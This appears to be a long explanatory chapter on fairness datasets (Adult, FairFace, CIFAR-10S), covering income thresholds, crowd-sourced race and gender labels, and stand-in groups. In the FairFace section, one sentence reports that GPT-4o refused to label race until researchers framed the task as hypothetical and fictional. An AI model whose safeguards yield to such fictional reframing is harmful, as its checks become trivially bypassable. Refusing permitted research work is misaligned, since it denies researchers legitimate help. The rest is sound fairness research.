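### How the threshold creates the difference

Ding and colleagues calculated that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. Because a percentile is the percentage of a group below a given value, these figures are also the accuracy of always predicting an income below $50,000.

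The ranking of the groups depends on the choice of threshold. If the task were to predict whether income exceeds $6,000, nearly everyone would have the positive label. The best constant answer would be "above", and it would be right more often for men than for women, because a smaller share of men have very low incomes. Accuracy would then probably be higher for men than for women, the reverse of the current ranking.

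The TV between the groups also depends on the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is so low that everyone is above it or so high that nobody is, and it rises and falls in between. Adult's 0.195 is the value at one threshold. The values at other thresholds cannot be calculated from the file because Becker and Kohavi, who donated it, replaced each income with one of two labels.

### Reconstructing the incomes

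To recover the dollar amounts, Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the 1994 Current Population Survey, which has more than 400 candidate variables. For each column in Adult, they searched for survey variables with a similar description and translated the survey's codes into Adult's. They accepted a variable only if every row in Adult exactly matched a survey record on that variable and on all those already matched.

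Thirteen of Adult's 15 columns, including income, passed this test. A fourteenth, country of origin, matched after the researchers recoded Russia and Guyana as unknown. The last column, a survey weight named "fnlwgt", had no exact match. Adult's creators had used this weight as one of their filters, which probably explains why the reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

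Ding and colleagues used the reconstruction to test two common fairness criteria. Both concern the model's prediction, Ŷ, where Ŷ=1 means "above the threshold".

Demographic parity, sometimes called statistical parity, requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is equal for all a. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) is equal for all a. The size of a violation is the difference between two groups' rates. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression violates demographic parity by about 5.5 points in favour of men, and equal opportunity by about 2 points in favour of women.

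A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity, since it identifies everyone with the positive label. It violates demographic parity by exactly the difference in base rates, which is 19.5 points for sex in Adult. The way to reach parity with the fewest mistakes is to label another 19.5% of women as high earners, because women are the smaller group. Women make up 33.2% of the rows, so this mislabels 6.4% of all rows. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity for sex can therefore be at most 93.6% accurate on the full file. An ordinary model already makes many mistakes, so parity may lower its accuracy by less than 6.4 points.

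The constant answer satisfies both criteria because it gives every group a positive rate of zero. Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of 15 datasets, and on three of them the model gave everyone the same answer and so got the best possible score for demographic parity. A fairness score needs a true positive rate or a similar figure beside it to rule out a constant answer.

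Zafar and colleagues measure parity as a ratio instead, following a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that one group's positive rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In Adult's labels, the positive rate for women is 36% of the rate for men, and the rate for non-white people is 60% of the rate for white people. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore fail this rule on both sex and race.

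### Three fairness methods at different thresholds

Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new gradient boosted decision tree for each value. Accuracy and violations of both criteria changed substantially with the threshold. They then applied three methods for achieving demographic parity. The first transforms the data before training so that it carries less information about the group. The second imposes the fairness criterion during training. The third adjusts the trained model's decisions separately for each group, without changing the model.

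All three methods lost significantly more accuracy in reaching parity when the income threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income of $26,000, than when it was near $50,000. A paper that tests only the standard $50,000 version of Adult will therefore tend to understate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness.

When the second method enforced demographic parity, its violation of equal opportunity rose steadily with the income threshold. How much the two criteria conflict therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, using only the second and third methods, and found that the results depended on the threshold in a similar way.

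At high thresholds, few people have the positive label, so estimates of the true positive rate become unreliable. The test set had 13,755 rows, of which only about 160 should be Black people with the positive label at the $50,000 threshold. Chance alone could move their true positive rate by seven or eight percentage points, so smaller differences between methods are weak evidence that the methods really differ.

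The researchers chose the first method's settings by a search at the $50,000 threshold and kept them for every other threshold, so some of its poorer performance elsewhere may come from unsuitable settings. The other two methods used standard implementations without such a search and showed the same general pattern.

### Who is in the sample

The base rates describe only the people who passed Adult's filters. UCI lists conditions on age, income and working hours, as well as a survey weight above 1. The makers intended these filters to remove unreliable records. They also remove anyone without paid work, so the gap in base rates applies only to workers.

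KDD Census-Income, a related dataset, shows how much such choices matter. It comes from the 1994 and 1995 surveys and uses the same $50,000 threshold, but it includes children and people without jobs. In Le Quy and colleagues' cleaned version, 10.0% of males and 2.5% of females are above the threshold. The gap is smaller than Adult's when measured as a difference, with a TV of 0.075, less than half of Adult's. It is larger when measured as a ratio, because the female rate is 25% of the male rate, compared with 36% in Adult.

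Adult also defines income differently from KDD Census-Income. It uses adjusted gross income, the amount on a US tax return after certain deductions, rather than a person's total income. A married couple who file jointly have a single adjusted gross income. If the survey file entered it under only one spouse, Adult's requirement of an income above $100 would have removed the other spouse, and the remaining spouse's label would describe the couple's income. This could help explain why women make up only a third of Adult, but it is a conjecture that would need checking against the survey records.

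Even among workers, the raw counts do not estimate national rates. The Census Bureau samples some households more heavily than others. In March 1994 it added 2,500 eligible housing units to obtain better information on the Hispanic population. The Bureau then gives each person a weight so that the sample as a whole represents the country. A weighted base rate for group a is

Σ wᵢ·yᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the members of group a

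where wᵢ is the weight and yᵢ is 1 for an income above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. In Adult, the weights in the "fnlwgt" column run from 13,492 to 1,490,400, so one row can count for 110 times as much as another.

The column is a poor input for a model because it describes the sampling rather than the person. Le Quy and colleagues discard it, as several earlier papers did. Estimating national base rates is closer to its purpose, but the estimates would be approximate. Fabris and colleagues caution that the column's precise definition is unknown, and Ding and colleagues could not match it exactly to any weight in the survey.

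### Features that reveal sex

Even with the "sex" column deleted, a model can infer sex almost perfectly for people whose "relationship" value is "Husband" or "Wife". These are two of the column's six possible values, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the documentation.

This matters for research on models that must not use sex. Zafar and colleagues, for example, aim to avoid disparate treatment, which they define as a decision that depends on the sensitive attribute. A model can meet this formal requirement on Adult by never reading the "sex" column and still use the "relationship" column to treat husbands and wives differently. The "relationship" column also reduces the feature overlap between men and women, because hardly any woman's row can match a husband's.

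Researchers handle the problem differently. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) uses only age, type of employer and education as inputs. Le Quy and colleagues merge the relationship values into "married" and "other" for part of their analysis. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) treats relationship as a sensitive attribute alongside race and sex, and divides it into people who live in a family and people who do not. Each choice creates a different prediction task, although all three papers call the dataset Adult.

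### ACSIncome and the folktables package

Ding and colleagues propose ACSIncome as a replacement for Adult. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and US residents must answer by law. ACSIncome uses the same filters on age, working hours and income as Adult. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 rows, 34 times as many as Adult.

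Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, a guide from an open-source fairness toolkit, lists ten features, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, sex and race. The relationship column has a single value for "husband or wife", so it no longer reveals sex. Race has nine categories, including one for people of two or more races. The label is each person's total income in dollars, and the user sets the threshold.

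Ding and colleagues distribute the data through folktables, a Python package. The data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, or 255 combinations of place and year, so a researcher can train a model in one state and test it in another. The package defines four other tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or public health insurance, and users can define their own.

At the default threshold of $50,000, always predicting "below" is correct for 63.1% of people in the 2018 ACSIncome data. In Adult, $50,000 was the 76th percentile, so the two default tasks split the income distribution at different points. Logistic regression reaches 77.1% accuracy on ACSIncome, 14 points above always predicting "below", compared with 9 points above on Adult.

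More data did not close the gap in true positive rates between white and Black people. In ACSIncome, a gradient boosted decision tree identified 66.5% of high-earning white people and 51.7% of high-earning Black people, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 points in the reconstructed Adult. Ding and colleagues attribute such gaps to persistent inequality, since incomes remain hard to predict from these features and the groups have different base rates. The two gaps use different effective thresholds, so they do not show that models' treatment of the groups became less equal between 1994 and 2018.

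### The dispute over retiring Adult

Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* states that Ding and colleagues intend their data to replace Adult. Their strongest reason is Adult's $50,000 income threshold, which affects how much unfairness appears, the trade-offs of correcting it and how methods compare. Fabris and colleagues add that the task is artificial, since few organisations need to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They also list errors in the data. For example, people tend to under-report their income in surveys, and the Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to protect privacy.

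Papers published in 2026 still use Adult. Monnier and colleagues call it "a standard fairness benchmark", and *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* uses it to compare private methods with an earlier non-private one. Fabris and colleagues say Adult remains in use because influential early papers used it, which gave later researchers an incentive to test on the same data. They also see merit in Adult because it records a real social process, includes sensitive attributes, has different base rates across groups, and lets researchers show that they did not invent data to suit their algorithm.

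Comparison with earlier results is a reasonable motive for using Adult, but those results are often hard to compare. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression is 85% accurate on Adult and Le Quy and colleagues' is 78.6% accurate, a larger difference than many of the improvements that papers report. Some researchers delete incomplete rows, some use three features and others a dozen, and many replace the original division into 32,561 training and 16,281 test rows with a random one. Results are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices.

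*FETA* (2022) uses the reconstructed Adult with a threshold of $30,000, because Ding and colleagues found the most severe unfairness near that level in their experiments. This is a harder test than a $50,000 threshold, but the paper still relies on a single threshold.

The case for retiring Adult is convincing when a paper makes claims about people, such as that a method benefits women or that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly, because Adult's threshold can produce both findings by itself. The case is weaker when a researcher only wants to check that new code reproduces a published number, which requires the old file. Researchers who need Adult for comparison can also run their method on the reconstruction at several thresholds to show whether their conclusion depends on the $50,000 cutoff. The dataset is small, so this takes little extra work.

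## Checking the demographic labels themselves: FairFace

FairFace's race, gender and age labels come from strangers who looked at a photograph, whereas the sex and race labels in Adult come from survey answers. An accuracy gap between two FairFace groups therefore depends on both the model and how these strangers labeled the faces.

### From Flickr photographs to labelled faces

Many earlier face datasets consist of photographs of politicians and celebrities, who may be older or more attractive than most people and usually pose for professional photographers. Kärkkäinen and Joo wanted more ordinary pictures, so they took most of their images from YFCC100M, a large public collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They ran a face detector on it without first choosing photographs by keyword, and kept faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels.

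White faces would have dominated a random sample, so Kärkkäinen and Joo first labelled 7,125 faces to estimate the demographic composition of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country, and stopped taking them from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from there.

This procedure makes the race groups more equal in size, but it also links race to country. A Black person in FairFace is probably less likely to be American than a Black person in a random sample of Flickr faces. Differences between race groups may then partly reflect differences in clothing, cameras or light between countries. NIST's two segmentation programs confounded the comparison of writers in a similar way.

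The labels come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

1. Three workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label.
2. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face. Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if these workers did not agree either.
3. They trained a model on the resulting labels, applied it to the whole dataset, and checked by hand every image for which the model and the label disagreed.

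With only two gender options, at least two of the three workers always agree, so the second step never removes a face because its gender is unclear. It does remove the faces whose race or age people find hardest to judge. The remaining faces are easier to classify than faces in general, so accuracy on FairFace will tend to overstate accuracy elsewhere.

The third step catches careless answers but not mistakes that many workers make. If workers regularly take members of one group for another, the model learns the same mistake, its predictions match their labels, and nobody looks at those images again.

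### Seven race categories

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from a US Census Bureau classification: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian separate groups because these "look clearly distinct". They dropped the Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group and the Native American group after finding very few examples of either. This left seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

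Latino is often treated as an ethnicity, a group that shares a culture and can include people of any race. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits, and they count Latino as a race because they assume observers can judge it from a face. Their results, described below, give little support to this assumption.

### Balance by race and balance by cell

The race groups are roughly equal in size. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, count 16,527 White faces in the training set, the most of any group, and 9,216 Middle Eastern faces, the fewest. These groups make up 19.1% and 10.6% of the images, compared with 14.3% each if all groups were equal. The total variation distance (TV) between the race shares and equal shares is 0.06. Gender is also close to even, with 53% of the faces labelled male.

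FairFace's training set is far from balanced by age. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, report 25,598 training images of people aged 20 to 29 and 842 of people over 70, a ratio of 30 to 1. The seven race, nine age and two gender categories combine into 126 intersectional groups, which would have 688 images each if they were equal in size. The smallest group, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22 images, and the largest, White women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972.

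The uneven age totals explain only part of this range. If race, age and gender were unrelated in FairFace, the group totals would give about 42 images of Middle Eastern women over 70 and about 2,290 of White women in their twenties. The dataset has half that many images of the first group and 30% more of the second. Balancing each attribute separately would therefore still leave some combinations short.

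Krug and Stober capped every cell at 640 images in their experiments, which left the small cells no larger. When they trained classifiers to tell the 126 cells apart, they used up to 128 images from each and held back a tenth for testing. That leaves about two test images for Middle Eastern women over 70, so the measured accuracy for that cell is almost certainly 0%, 50% or 100%.

Sparse cells can also lead to worse models. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) trained a gender classifier on FairFace, and it recognised 57.9% of women aged 60 to 69 as women. Training on BalancedFace, a dataset with extra images for underrepresented groups, raised this to 63.2%. The gain is modest, and small cells were not the FairFace model's only problem, since it recognised only 79.2% of White women.

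### Label overlap between race groups

The target label determines how much imbalance matters. With gender as the target, two race groups can have nearly identical label distributions. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports 7,826 White training images of one gender and 8,701 of the other, and 6,141 and 6,146 for East Asian images. The White split is 47.4% to 52.6% and the East Asian split is almost even, so the TV between them is 0.026 and the label overlap is 0.974.

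With age as the target, the overlap between two groups is the smaller of their shares in each of the nine age bands, added together. Krug and Stober chart the counts for all 126 cells, and the public files include every image's race and age labels, so a few lines of code can compute the overlap for any two races.

This result does not guarantee that both groups include people over 70. Suppose all 842 people over 70 in the training set were White, and another race group had the same age distribution as the White group up to 70. People over 70 would make up 5.1% of the White group, and the label overlap would still be 0.949, but a model would have no training examples of people over 70 from the other group. When a target label is rare, the counts in its cells are more informative than the overlap.

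### What a majority vote hides

The released data doesn't show whether a label received two votes or three. Hugging Face's dataset card lists a single race, gender and age band for each image, but no record of the votes.

Suppose 60% of all workers would call a certain face Latino and 40% would call it White. A random panel of three, deciding by majority, would label it Latino 65% of the time and White 35% of the time. FairFace would record either label as if it were certain. Two similar faces could therefore end up in different groups because different workers labeled them.

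Race predictions show where the labels are often in doubt. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a neural network on FairFace and tested it on new images from Twitter, news media and photographs of protests. Mechanical Turk workers had labelled these images too, so accuracy here means agreement with the workers' impressions.

| Race label | Training images | Correct race predictions on new images |
|---|---|---|
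| White | 16,527 | 92.8% |
| Black | 12,233 | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 12,287 | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 9,216 | 74.2% |
| Indian | 12,319 | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 10,795 | 37.6% |
| Latino | 13,367 | 24.7% |

A shortage of examples cannot explain the low accuracy for Latino faces in the last row, because Latino is the second-largest group in the training set. Middle Eastern is the smallest, and the model classifies those faces correctly three times as often. When Kärkkäinen and Joo merged East and Southeast Asian into one category, its accuracy was 88.3%, so many of the errors for these two groups probably come from mistaking one for the other.

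Newer models have the same difficulty. AlDahoul and colleagues tested several on FairFace's own test images, first with the two Asian groups merged and then with them separate. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released by OpenAI in 2024, scored 76.4% with the groups merged and 68% with them separate. A model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task fell from 81.1% to 75.7%. GPT-4o at first refused to identify anyone's race, and answered only after the researchers described the task as hypothetical and fictional.

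People also disagree with each other. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, asked two annotators to judge the race or ethnicity of people in 648 web images, using almost the same seven categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between the annotators and a trained classifier, so the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

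Annotators often disagreed about whether a face was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether it was East or Southeast Asian. They also disagreed about Black versus Latino and Middle Eastern versus South Asian. Girrbach and colleagues had used the classifier's labels to choose the images, which they say made agreement higher than in other studies. When people disagree this much, a prediction that differs from the label is not necessarily wrong, and a larger model may not match the labels any better.

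The same category name can also mean different things in different datasets. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) compares four face datasets that all use the categories East Asian, South Asian, White and Black, and gives two reasons to expect inconsistency. Annotators have different ideas of race, and each dataset uses tens of thousands of faces to represent billions of people, so two datasets may sample different parts of the same population. A classifier's accuracy for "South Asian" on one dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy for that category on another.

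### Skin colour as an alternative

Some researchers group faces by skin colour instead of race. A common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which a program can calculate from the pixels without asking anyone's opinion. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, define it as

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

where L* is the lightness of the skin in the image and b* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. Lighter skin gives a higher angle.

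Kärkkäinen and Joo give three reasons for preferring race labels. The first is that lighting affects measured skin tone. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45 degrees. If dimmer light lowers L* to 50 and leaves b* unchanged, the same skin has an ITA of 0 degrees. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) give an example from *WIDER-FAIR*, their hand-labelled face dataset, in which lighting makes Barack Obama's skin tone look different in two pictures.

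Their second reason is that skin colour varies widely within each race, and even for one person over time. The third is that race involves many features of appearance, while skin colour is a single number. When they measured ITA in FairFace, the distributions overlapped so much that ITA could not separate many of the races, such as East Asian and White. Moussi and colleagues add that European Union law generally protects people on the basis of racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone.

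In the later, published version of their paper, Kärkkäinen and Joo acknowledge that annotators are subjective. They also report results by skin colour and test commercial gender classifiers on 7,476 FairFace images. Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers were more accurate for Indian faces than for White faces, although the Indian faces were darker on average. Kärkkäinen and Joo conclude that skin colour alone is not enough to study a model's bias.

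Amazon's result supports this well, but Microsoft's is less clear. Microsoft's software failed to detect many of the faces, and the comparison counts each missed face as an error. Among the faces it detected, it classified gender correctly for about 98.5% of White people and 98.3% of Indian people. Its apparent advantage for Indian faces came from detecting more of them, not from classifying their gender better.

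Lafargue and colleagues nonetheless prefer a skin scale, the Fitzpatrick classification, because dermatologists have defined it thoroughly by how skin reacts to sun. But their three non-expert annotators could hardly tell types III and IV apart and rarely all agreed on them, so the researchers merged the two. A skin scale is suitable for studying how a camera or model handles dark skin, though studying racial discrimination requires race labels of some kind.

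### Objections to reading race from a face

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses FairFace for its main study of people but also criticises the dataset. The paper argues that race is a social construct whose categories depend on place and culture, while Kärkkäinen and Joo present FairFace's categories as objective. They took a US classification, separated groups that looked distinct to them and removed groups that were scarce. They did not report whether the workers who labelled the images had training or reference images, and did not consider how the workers' own backgrounds would affect their judgements.

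The objection to the gender labels is more fundamental. According to the paper, gender is neither binary nor visible from the outside, so the labels exclude non-binary people by design. Agreement among annotators does not answer this objection, because even when three annotators choose the same label, none of them can see the person's gender. The paper refers to "black-annotated" rather than Black faces as a reminder that annotators assigned the label.

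These objections are strongest when a study treats the labels as facts about the people in the pictures. They matter less when the question is whether a model makes more errors on faces that observers perceive as Black, because perceived race is then what the study needs to measure. Even then, the observers should be people whose perceptions matter for the application, and FairFace does not report who its workers were.

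Asking the people in the photographs avoids some of these problems. In Meta's Casual Conversations dataset, participants gave their own age and gender. The Chicago Face Database contains studio photographs of people who identified their own race and gender. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used this database to check a classifier trained on FairFace. The classifier's predictions matched people's own answers 97% of the time for gender. For race, they matched about 90% of the time after the researchers merged the classifier's seven categories into four.

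That leaves a mismatch for about one person in ten, even with four broad categories. Some of these mismatches are model errors, and others may be people who identify with one race but look to strangers like another. Self-reported race is not necessarily the right label for a study, because it records identity, and a system that responds to appearance may treat people according to how they look. Collecting both self-reported and perceived race would show how often the two differ.

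### The original results on new images

Kärkkäinen and Joo's main evidence for FairFace is that models trained on it work better on photographs from other sources. They trained the same kind of network on FairFace and on three earlier face datasets, UTKFace, LFWA+ and CelebA, and tested gender classification on the Twitter, media and protest images. The table gives the average accuracy over the three test sets.

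| Training data | Women | Men | Men's accuracy minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.0% | 95.9% | 0.9 points |
| UTKFace | 84.3% | 93.1% | 8.8 points |
| LFWA+ | 62.0% | 94.3% | 32.3 points |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 82.9% | −11.8 points |

FairFace is larger than UTKFace and LFWA+, which could explain its advantage. To test this, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on only 9,000 FairFace images. It was 92.6% accurate overall, compared with 90.4% for the model trained on UTKFace, which has about 20,000 images, and 87.0% for the one trained on CelebA, which has about 200,000. A dataset's composition therefore seems to matter more than its size.

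The FairFace model's average accuracy gap between women and men is less than one point, partly because gaps in opposite directions offset each other across the three image sets. The model was 1.3 points more accurate for women on the Twitter images, but more accurate for men on the media and protest images, by 2.3 and 1.9 points. Each of these gaps is larger than the average, but still small compared with those of the other models.

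Differences between groups defined by both race and gender are larger. The FairFace model classified 99.1% of Middle Eastern men correctly but only 87.3% of East Asian men, a gap of 11.8 percentage points that a comparison of all men with all women does not reveal.

### Lighting and image quality within groups

Accuracy can vary with the conditions of the photograph as well as with demographic group. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) examined the two together. They estimated illumination from the brightness of each FairFace image and image quality from its sharpness, and divided each measure into low, medium and high. They then tested two gender classifiers on every combination of race, age, illumination, quality and facial accessories that had enough images.

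One of the classifiers, a ResNet-50, was 92.8% accurate overall and 83.4% accurate on low-quality images. In the worst combination, its accuracy was 71.7%, 21 points below its overall accuracy. The other classifier, a newer type, had almost the same gap. A table of accuracy by race and gender would not show such groups.

The true drop may be smaller, because the worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. The smallest group that can produce the published figure of 71.74% has 46 images, 33 of them classified correctly. If accuracy were 83.4% for every group of low-quality images, about one in 30 groups of that size would do as badly or worse. Race, age and illumination can divide the low-quality images into dozens of groups, so an audit may well find one like this even if demographics make no further difference. The effect of low image quality itself is much better established.

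Brightness is also an imperfect measure of lighting. FairFace images are close crops, so skin fills much of the picture, and an image of a dark-skinned face in good light can be as dark as one of a light-skinned face in poor light. The "low illumination" group may therefore contain more dark-skinned people, which would mix the effect of lighting with that of skin colour.

Aslam and colleagues also tried six ways to improve accuracy in the groups where the classifiers did worst. Training on images with random changes in brightness, blur and noise raised the newer classifier's worst-group accuracy from 71.4% to 77.4%. Combining these changes with more frequent sampling of rare groups lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 68.6%. No method worked consistently across the datasets and models they tested.

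### Labelling other datasets automatically

Few image datasets record demographic attributes, and labelling millions of pictures by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a classifier trained on FairFace instead. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), for example, used one to assign race, gender and age to computer-generated faces before testing face recognition on them. The study kept only faces labelled Black, White or Asian and removed those labelled as under ten.

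Demographic estimates for the same data can vary with the classifier. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) labelled faces in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, with both FairFace's classifier and another called DeepFace. The share of men was 57% to 61% with FairFace's classifier and above 70% with DeepFace. Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% of people as White, but FairFace's labelled more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian. The finding that men and White people predominate is fairly secure, but the estimated shares of the smaller groups depend on the classifier.

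Simple arithmetic shows how such errors carry over. Let p be a group's true share, t the proportion of its members that the classifier recognises, and f the proportion of everyone else that it wrongly assigns to the group. The measured share is

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that 10% of the people in a dataset are Latino. The FairFace model recognised 24.7% of Latino faces in new images. If it also labels 2% of other people as Latino, the measured Latino share is 0.1 × 24.7% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.3%, less than half the true share. About 42% of the people labelled Latino belong to other groups.

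Wrong group labels also distort accuracy gaps. If a second model errs on 20% of Latino people and 5% of everyone else, its error among people labelled Latino will be about 13.7%, because many of them are not Latino. Its error among people not labelled Latino will be about 6.2%, because they include the Latino people the classifier missed. The measured gap will be about 7.5 points, when the true gap is 15. This assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If blurred photographs mislead both models, the measured gap can be too large.

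A researcher who knows t and f can solve the equation for the true share:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

This correction assumes that t and f are the same in the new dataset as in the one used to measure them, which holds under label shift with race as the label. Small departures from this assumption matter when t is low. If f were 3% in the Latino example but the researcher still used 2%, the corrected share would be 14% instead of 10%. A hand-labelled sample from the new dataset is the safest way to estimate both rates.

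Lafargue and colleagues label gender and age with FairFace's classifier, the most accurate of those they compared, and test statistically whether groups differ by more than its errors could explain. Girrbach and colleagues instead trained their own classifiers to label 200 million detected people and included "unclear" as an answer. Their race classifier was 87.4% accurate on test images for which three other models had agreed on the label. This selection removed the difficult cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the classifier is on them.

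Classifier errors are hardest to undo when the classifier is used to select images for a dataset. Moussi and colleagues describe an earlier project that used a model based on FairFace to stop collecting faces from overrepresented groups, and warn that the model's biases could pass into the data. For example, a model that misclassifies Latino faces as White will exclude those faces once there are enough White ones, and later labelling cannot recover them. Moussi and colleagues labelled their 16,256 images by hand and left out any image with a face whose ethnicity or sex was unclear, but all the labels reflect one person's judgement.

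## Using stand-in groups: CIFAR-10 and coloured digits

Demographic labels are expensive to collect and, as FairFace shows, often doubtful. Some researchers therefore test fairness methods on stand-in groups, which are groups of examples that share a non-demographic attribute. CIFAR-10 contains only images of animals and vehicles, so any paper that reports "fairness" on it uses stand-in groups. The simplest choice is to treat each object class as a group. The alternative is to add an artificial attribute, such as colour, and correlate it with the target label.

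### Classes as groups

If each class is a group, the total variation distance (TV) between the label distributions of cats and trucks is 1 and their label overlap is 0. The same holds for any two classes in any dataset, so these values give no information about CIFAR-10.

Most fairness criteria also aren't meaningful when the classes themselves are the groups. Demographic parity would require a model to predict "cat" as often for trucks as for cats. Its predictions would then be unrelated to the true class, and with ten classes of equal size its accuracy would be 10%. Equal opportunity compares two groups' true positive rates for the same label, but only one group has any members with that label. Only accuracy by class remains, so "unfair" means that the model classifies some classes less accurately than others.

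*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) sets A equal to Y to simplify its theory. It defines fairness as accuracy parity, which requires each group's error rate to be close to the overall rate. In one example, a model separates two equally common classes using a single number. One class has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 5. By the paper's formulas, the most accurate threshold is about 0.80, where the model errs on 4% of the narrow class and 48% of the wide one. Equal error rates require a threshold of −0.67, where the model errs on 37% of both.

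Accuracy parity therefore raises the overall error from 26% to 37%. The density of inputs is also nearly three times as high at the new threshold, so a small disturbance changes more of the model's answers, which is the vulnerability in the paper's title. However, the result depends on each group having a single label, because moving the threshold to reduce one group's error then raises the other's. Groups of people usually contain both labels, so the experiments that Tran and colleagues ran on face images are more relevant to them than the proof is.

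### One method on CIFAR-10 and FairFace

*Test-Time Collective Action* applies a single method to CIFAR-10's classes and to FairFace's demographic groups. The paper considers a company whose image classifier works badly for some users, and asks what those users can do if the company doesn't fix it. They cooperate as follows:

1. They send the classifier a pool of images and record the probabilities that it returns.
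2. They train five imitation models on these answers.
3. For each target label in the affected groups, they compute one small change to the pixels that moves the imitations' answers towards that label.
4. Each affected user adds the change for the correct label to a picture before sending it.

The affected groups are the 10% of groups with the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this is one class. On FairFace, where the target label is gender, a group is a combination of gender and race or of gender and age.

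In most settings, a pool of 500 queries was enough to raise accuracy for the affected groups. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class reached at least 85% in several settings. On FairFace, each gender's pixel change produced the correct answer for nearly 100% of the faces labelled with that gender.

The FairFace result is less impressive than it looks, because a change aimed at one gender label also made the classifier give that label to 65% to 85% of the faces with the other label. The change for "woman", for example, raises accuracy in a group of only women because it makes the classifier answer "woman" for most faces. On CIFAR-10, a change aimed at one class was much less likely to make the classifier assign that class to pictures of other classes. The two tests were not equally strict, since FairFace has only two target labels and the researchers allowed pixel changes about four times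 as large there.

A defence that adds random noise weakened the users' method on both datasets, but the results again differed. On FairFace, the defended classifier with the users' correction was still more accurate for the affected groups than the original classifier without it. On CIFAR-10, it barely matched the original. A researcher who had tested only CIFAR-10 would be more pessimistic about the users' chances.

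Like CIFAR-10's classes, each FairFace group contains only one target label, because the group's definition includes gender. Black women and White women have a label overlap of 1, so a difference in accuracy between them is a difference in true positive rates. Comparing Black women with Black men, whose label overlap is 0, mixes race-specific errors with the classifier's general tendency to predict one gender over the other.

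Treating classes as groups is reasonable in the paper's example of a photo-sharing site, where each group is the people who upload a certain kind of picture. If the site's classifier often mislabels cats, people who post pictures of cats reach a smaller audience. CIFAR-10 has no record of uploaders, so it can't show who these people would be.

### Pairs of classes

In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) divided Fashion-MNIST's ten classes into five pairs, such as T-shirt and shirt, and treated each pair as a group. One class in each pair is labelled 0 and the other 1, so each group contains both labels. A single model learns to predict this label for all five pairs.

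Since the classes are equal in size, every group is half zeros and half ones, and the label overlap between any two groups is 1. The groups differ in how hard their two garments are to tell apart. Shekhar and colleagues tested a procedure that collects more training data from whichever group currently has the highest error. It collected most of its additional data from T-shirts versus shirts and pullovers versus coats, the pairs that classifiers most often confuse. The researchers built a similar test from CIFAR-10.

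This design suits questions about groups that differ in difficulty. Unlike in demographic data, though, the label doesn't mean the same thing across groups. In Adult, an income above $50,000 is the same outcome for women and men, but here the label 1 means a different garment in each group.

### CIFAR-10S

An artificial attribute avoids this problem because the groups share the same classes. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10S by converting some of CIFAR-10's images to greyscale. In five of the ten classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are grey. The proportions are reversed in the other five, so half of all training images are in colour. For testing, they made two copies of the original 10,000 test images, one in colour and one in grey.

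| Group | Share of each mostly colour class | Share of each mostly grey class |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, training | 19% | 1% |
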